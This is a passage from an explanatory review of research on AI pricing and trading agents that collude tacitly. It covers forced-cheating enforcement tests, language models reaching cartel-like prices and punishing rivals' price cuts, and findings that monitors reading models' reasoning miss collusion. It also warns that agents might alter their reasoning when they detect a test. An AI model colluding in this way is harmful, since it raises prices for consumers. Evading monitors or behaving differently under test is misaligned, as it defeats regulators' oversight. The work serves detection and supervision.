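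Even so, the harm could be considerable. According to Goldstein (2026), both kinds of restraint reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. Goldstein also describes newer simulations in which programs that plan ahead learned to create bubbles by buying aggressively together, then caused a crash-like fall by selling together. Unlike restraint, this strategy produces orders that an exchange could see, although the programs still need not send each other messages.

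### Do high profits prove collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this behaviour collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, yet Dou and colleagues use the word and its variants 322 times while denying any agreement or intent. The objection has legal weight because competition law mainly targets agreements between people. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have traditionally looked for communication between traders, which these programs did not need. However, the objection does not show that the higher profits are harmless.

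Another objection is that high profits can have causes that have nothing to do with coordination. Tran and Yu define collusion by enforcement: a firm that cheats must expect its rivals to punish it. They cite several earlier studies that trace apparent collusion to the way programs learn. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, also argue that high profits alone prove nothing. They add three tests:

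- whether rivals punish an agent that starts to compete, then return to their old behaviour
- whether profits fall when agents learn with little memory and little concern for the future
- whether an agent could gain at first by competing but would earn less once the others responded

In their simulated electricity market, some cases of high profits passed these tests and others did not clearly do so.

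### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu test enforcement directly with a program that copies a running market, including the agents' notes and the upcoming random numbers. In the copy, the program forces one agent to cheat for one round, then compares the rival's behaviour in the two markets. Suppose two sellers charge $1.81 and the program makes one charge $1.63. If the rival also drops to $1.63, it has followed the whole cut. A seller maximizing only its current profit would follow 29% to 44% of such a cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

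The test can distinguish agents whose prices and profits look alike. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices against different rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that copied their prices earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, and those trained against a rival that often undercut them earned 1.49 times. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs, but they reacted differently when one agent was forced to cut its price by 10%. In the first kind, the other agent ignored the cut, so the agent that made it gained. In the one pair of the second kind shown in detail, the other agent matched the cut in full, and the agent that made it lost money.

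The second kind of enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In the pairs without enforcement, either owner could earn more by lowering its agent's prices. Those high prices might therefore disappear once one owner noticed this, whereas an enforced cartel gives both owners a reason to keep prices high.

In the trading market, the test only partly supports Dou and colleagues' account of punishment. With ordinary noise, learning traders earned most of the extra profit a cartel would earn, but rivals did not respond when a trader cheated, and cheating was profitable. This fits the over-pruning explanation. When noise was low, rivals traded more aggressively after a forced deviation, but cheating was still profitable.

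Tran and Yu also tested language models that were prompted but not specially trained. In the trading market, none punished a rival unless prompted to, and none earned more than competing traders would. Some still looked like a cartel because they didn't adjust their trading to how much the market could absorb. Two Qwen3-8B traders appeared extremely competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one. Among the pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

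These results do not show that today's trading agents are safe. The trained models were very small, the newest prompted model was GPT-5.5, and the test might miss agents that punish only large or repeated cheating.

The same method would improve the market-division experiment. Researchers could force Firm 1 to sell 20 units of Firm 2's good and see whether Firm 2 retaliates. If Firm 2 retaliated, penalties would be a natural remedy. If it did nothing, the agents might have specialized because they misunderstood the market or because each had a cheaper good. Lin and colleagues inferred a fear of retaliation from the agents' choices and notes, which are weaker evidence than the result of a forced test.

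### What an agent's reasoning reveals

A regulator might look for collusion by reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this approach with nine models that set prices for two or three competing firms. It compared the influences mentioned in each model's reasoning, such as a rival's price, with those that statistical tests found in its pricing.

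Four models earned more than the competitive profit. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured, and how well their reasoning matched their behaviour with two firms. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8% | 35.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 27.1% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.0% | 18.5% | 0.86 |
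| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 9.6% | 0.89 |

GPT-5 kept prices well above the competitive level, but a monitor that looked for gaps between reasoning and behaviour would have rated it the best of the nine models. Across all nine, how closely a model's reasoning matched its behaviour had no clear relationship with collusion.

Reading the text can still help in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly wrote about cooperating and then priced accordingly, which a regulator reading its reasoning could have noticed. But Mistral 7B earned profits above the competitive level, though only slightly, with no cooperative language in its reasoning, so a lack of suspicious text is poor evidence of competition.

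Suspicious text doesn't prove that a model will act on it either. In Tran and Yu's pricing test, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never started one.

Lee and Park's measure of intent is also rough. A price counts as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's previous price. Two firms that both stayed at the monopoly price would therefore count as neutral, although a stable cartel would behave this way.

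### What a supervisor would need

Ren and colleagues point out that one firm's records can't settle whether two firms have divided a market. In the worked example, Firm 1's records would show that it sold 60 units of A and none of B, even though B sold for $70 and Firm 1 could make it for $50. An investigator could reasonably ask why Firm 1 didn't sell B. But Firm 1 could have stayed out by mistake, to avoid complexity or for fear of retaliation, and its records don't show how Firm 2 would have responded if Firm 1 had sold B.

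A supervisor therefore needs comparable records from all the firms in a market. Ren and colleagues recommend a standard set of records that would let a supervisor calculate market-wide measures without relying on any agent's explanation. Public contests in which agents trade on a blockchain could be a good place to test these measures, because anyone can check the trades.

Records of contact between the firms' agents would also be useful. In a simulated auction that Ren and colleagues review, sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. An owner loses little by blocking such messages, since a trading agent rarely needs to talk to a competitor's agent. But blocking them would not have prevented market division in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the agents had no way to communicate.

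Market data can identify cases to investigate, and a forced-cheating test can then show whether anyone enforces the high prices. A supervisor can't safely run that test in a live market, because the forced trade would involve real money and could move prices for others. Tran and Yu suggest testing a copy of the agent in a replica of its market. The firms would have to supply their agents' actual models, prompts and memories, since each can change the result. Lee and Park warn that an agent might adapt its reasoning if it detects the test, so the replica would have to look like an ordinary trading day.
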